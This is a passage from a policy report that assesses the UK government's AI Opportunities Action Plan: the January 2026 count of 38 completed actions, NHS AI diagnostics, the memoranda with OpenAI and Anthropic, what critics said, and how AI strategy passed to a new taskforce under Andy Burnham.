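The X-ray figures are much more substantial. They imply that the NHS took about 7.2 million chest X-rays over the period DSIT counted, and that AI helped with a third of them. DSIT also wrote that this was speeding up diagnoses and improving care, but the number of scans doesn't show whether it was. To find out, the NHS would need to compare how long patients waited for a diagnosis, how many cancers doctors found or missed, and how many healthy people they sent for unnecessary tests.

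The government had begun this work before the Action Plan. Clifford cited the NHS's £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund, which covered 66 hospital trusts, as an example of how to buy AI on a large scale. The plan may have helped the NHS extend it, but Clifford was already using the most advanced of the five tools as a model when he wrote the plan.

Kendall did claim one outcome elsewhere in the report, that the NHS was using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients. If correct, that matters more than most of the 38 actions combined, but she gave no study, number of patients or comparison group to support it.

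#### After January 2026

The government set 2026 deadlines for three of the tools: March for the tutoring tenders, May for the regional planning trials, and spring for Extract. It does not appear to have published a second progress report on the plan, so the January positions are the most recent that cover all five tools.

### Why the count is compatible with no OpenAI trials

The OpenAI memorandum is not one of the 50 actions. DSIT and OpenAI signed it six months after Clifford's plan came out, and the progress report does not mention it. The government could therefore meet 38 actions, or all 50, without trying any OpenAI products.

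Action 33, on partnerships with AI companies, is the one most closely connected to the OpenAI agreement. Ministers had already cited Anthropic's memorandum as evidence of progress on the plan. In May 2025 Lord Vallance, then science minister, listed its signing among the plan's achievements when answering a question about the plan. Feryal Clark, a junior DSIT minister, did the same on 17 July, four days before OpenAI signed.

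These answers make it more likely that the government saw the memoranda as part of its work on action 33. They also suggest that ministers considered signing one an achievement in itself. Since DSIT had promised only to explore partnerships, it could reasonably have marked action 33 as met even if the companies never ran a pilot.

The pilot actions are no more affected by what happened with OpenAI, because they are about frameworks, staff, data and purchasing. DSIT was in any case running pilots with other companies, such as the one for GOV.UK Chat. The count would probably still have been 38 if DSIT had run ten successful trials with OpenAI in 2025.

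Critics can fairly object that the count of 38 gives the public very little information about whether partnerships with AI companies improve public services. But the lack of OpenAI trials does not prove that the count was false, which would require evidence that DSIT had marked a particular action as met without doing the work.

### How the government and others judged the first year

The government had good evidence that it had been active. DSIT counted £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025. It credited the five AI Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Starmer wrote that the country had "moved decisively from ambition to delivery".

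Elsewhere in the report, DSIT listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the things still to do. This is more accurate, because designating a zone does not produce a data centre. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), published about two weeks before the count, reported that ground preparation had started at only one of the four zones announced by then. Ten weeks after the count, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which it had planned for one of the zones.

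The title of City AM's article comes from Ben Pritchard, chief executive of AVK, which supplies power systems to data centres. He blamed the shortage of electricity for holding back growth. Pritchard has a commercial interest in the problem, but long waits for grid connections are well documented, and City AM reported delays of eight to ten years in some cases. City AM also found that only £456.5 million of the £20.2 billion raised by leading British AI firms, just over 2%, had come from the government. It concluded that the plan had succeeded if judged only by the money invested.

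techUK was warmer and "strongly welcomed" the plan. It saw the new institutions, skills programmes and computing plans as necessary foundations. But it wrote that the actions most closely tied to real-world impact were the ones still in progress, and that success would depend less on the number of actions "completed on paper" than on the use of AI across the economy and public services. techUK's members sell technology and had taken part in the government's announcements that week, so it had every reason to be generous, which makes its caution more persuasive. Its point about scaling also agrees with what GDS learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars.

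Government research published in the same week as the count was another reason for caution. According to techUK, the research found that businesses' use of AI was still uneven and mostly limited to narrow, ready-made products.

Completing an action in the plan does not necessarily solve the problem behind it. In *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver?*, the Open Data Institute, which promotes better use of data, found that chatbots such as ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about public services, partly because the government did not publish its information in formats that suit AI. Action 9 was to publish guidelines on releasing government data for AI, and DSIT had done that by January, but the answers will improve only if departments follow the guidelines.

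Six weeks before the count, Kendall described a more demanding way to judge success. Kendall (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah's committee that she was committed to measuring the "real-world impact" of her department's work. She said DSIT would track, among other things, the extent of responsible AI adoption across government. The progress report has no overall figure for this adoption, only examples such as Minute.

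Her letter also contains the best defence of counting actions. She pointed out that the benefits of technology programmes can take years to appear and are hard to attribute to any one investment. A year after the plan, the government could show that it had set up a scholarship or a supercomputer, but not yet what either had done for the economy. This is a good reason to report on actions in the first year, but evaluators can measure the time saved by a meeting tool or the wait for an X-ray result within months.

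### The plan under Andy Burnham

The government does not appear to have updated the count since January 2026. DSIT had tracked the plan until the department was broken up in July, when Andy Burnham's new AI Taskforce took over running AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government as Lord Vallance* (2026) named Lord Vallance as the taskforce's chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister. He had left as science minister shortly before DSIT closed, according to UKTN's *Vallance appointed chair of new PM’s AI taskforce* (2026).

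The Cabinet Office did not mention the 50 actions in its announcement of 24 July. It took the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model because that team had real power and answered clearly to the Prime Minister. The vaccine effort also had an outcome that anyone could check, the number of people vaccinated, but the Cabinet Office announced no comparable target for AI.

Burnham has not cancelled the plan either. The OECD's AI policy database listed it as active on 30 July, but the entry still named DSIT as the responsible organisation, eight days after the government announced the department's closure. The listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the new government was working through the remaining actions.

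Some of the work has continued under other names. In June 2026, shortly before the change of government, the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) update reported a year's progress on a related strategy that also covers AI skills and infrastructure. Kendall had told Onwurah that every action in that strategy would have a single accountable owner, with metrics and headline targets. The January report named no single accountable owner for any of the 50 actions.

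In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced new money for several things that the Action Plan had started or supported, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will together give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Their contribution is more concrete than anything in OpenAI's memorandum, although the Treasury did not connect the two.

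Days before that announcement, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, called for an AI sovereignty plan, apparently meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. It warned that the UK risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026). Clifford had wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". The only action he recommended in that part of the Action Plan was to create a new unit, which the government had done.
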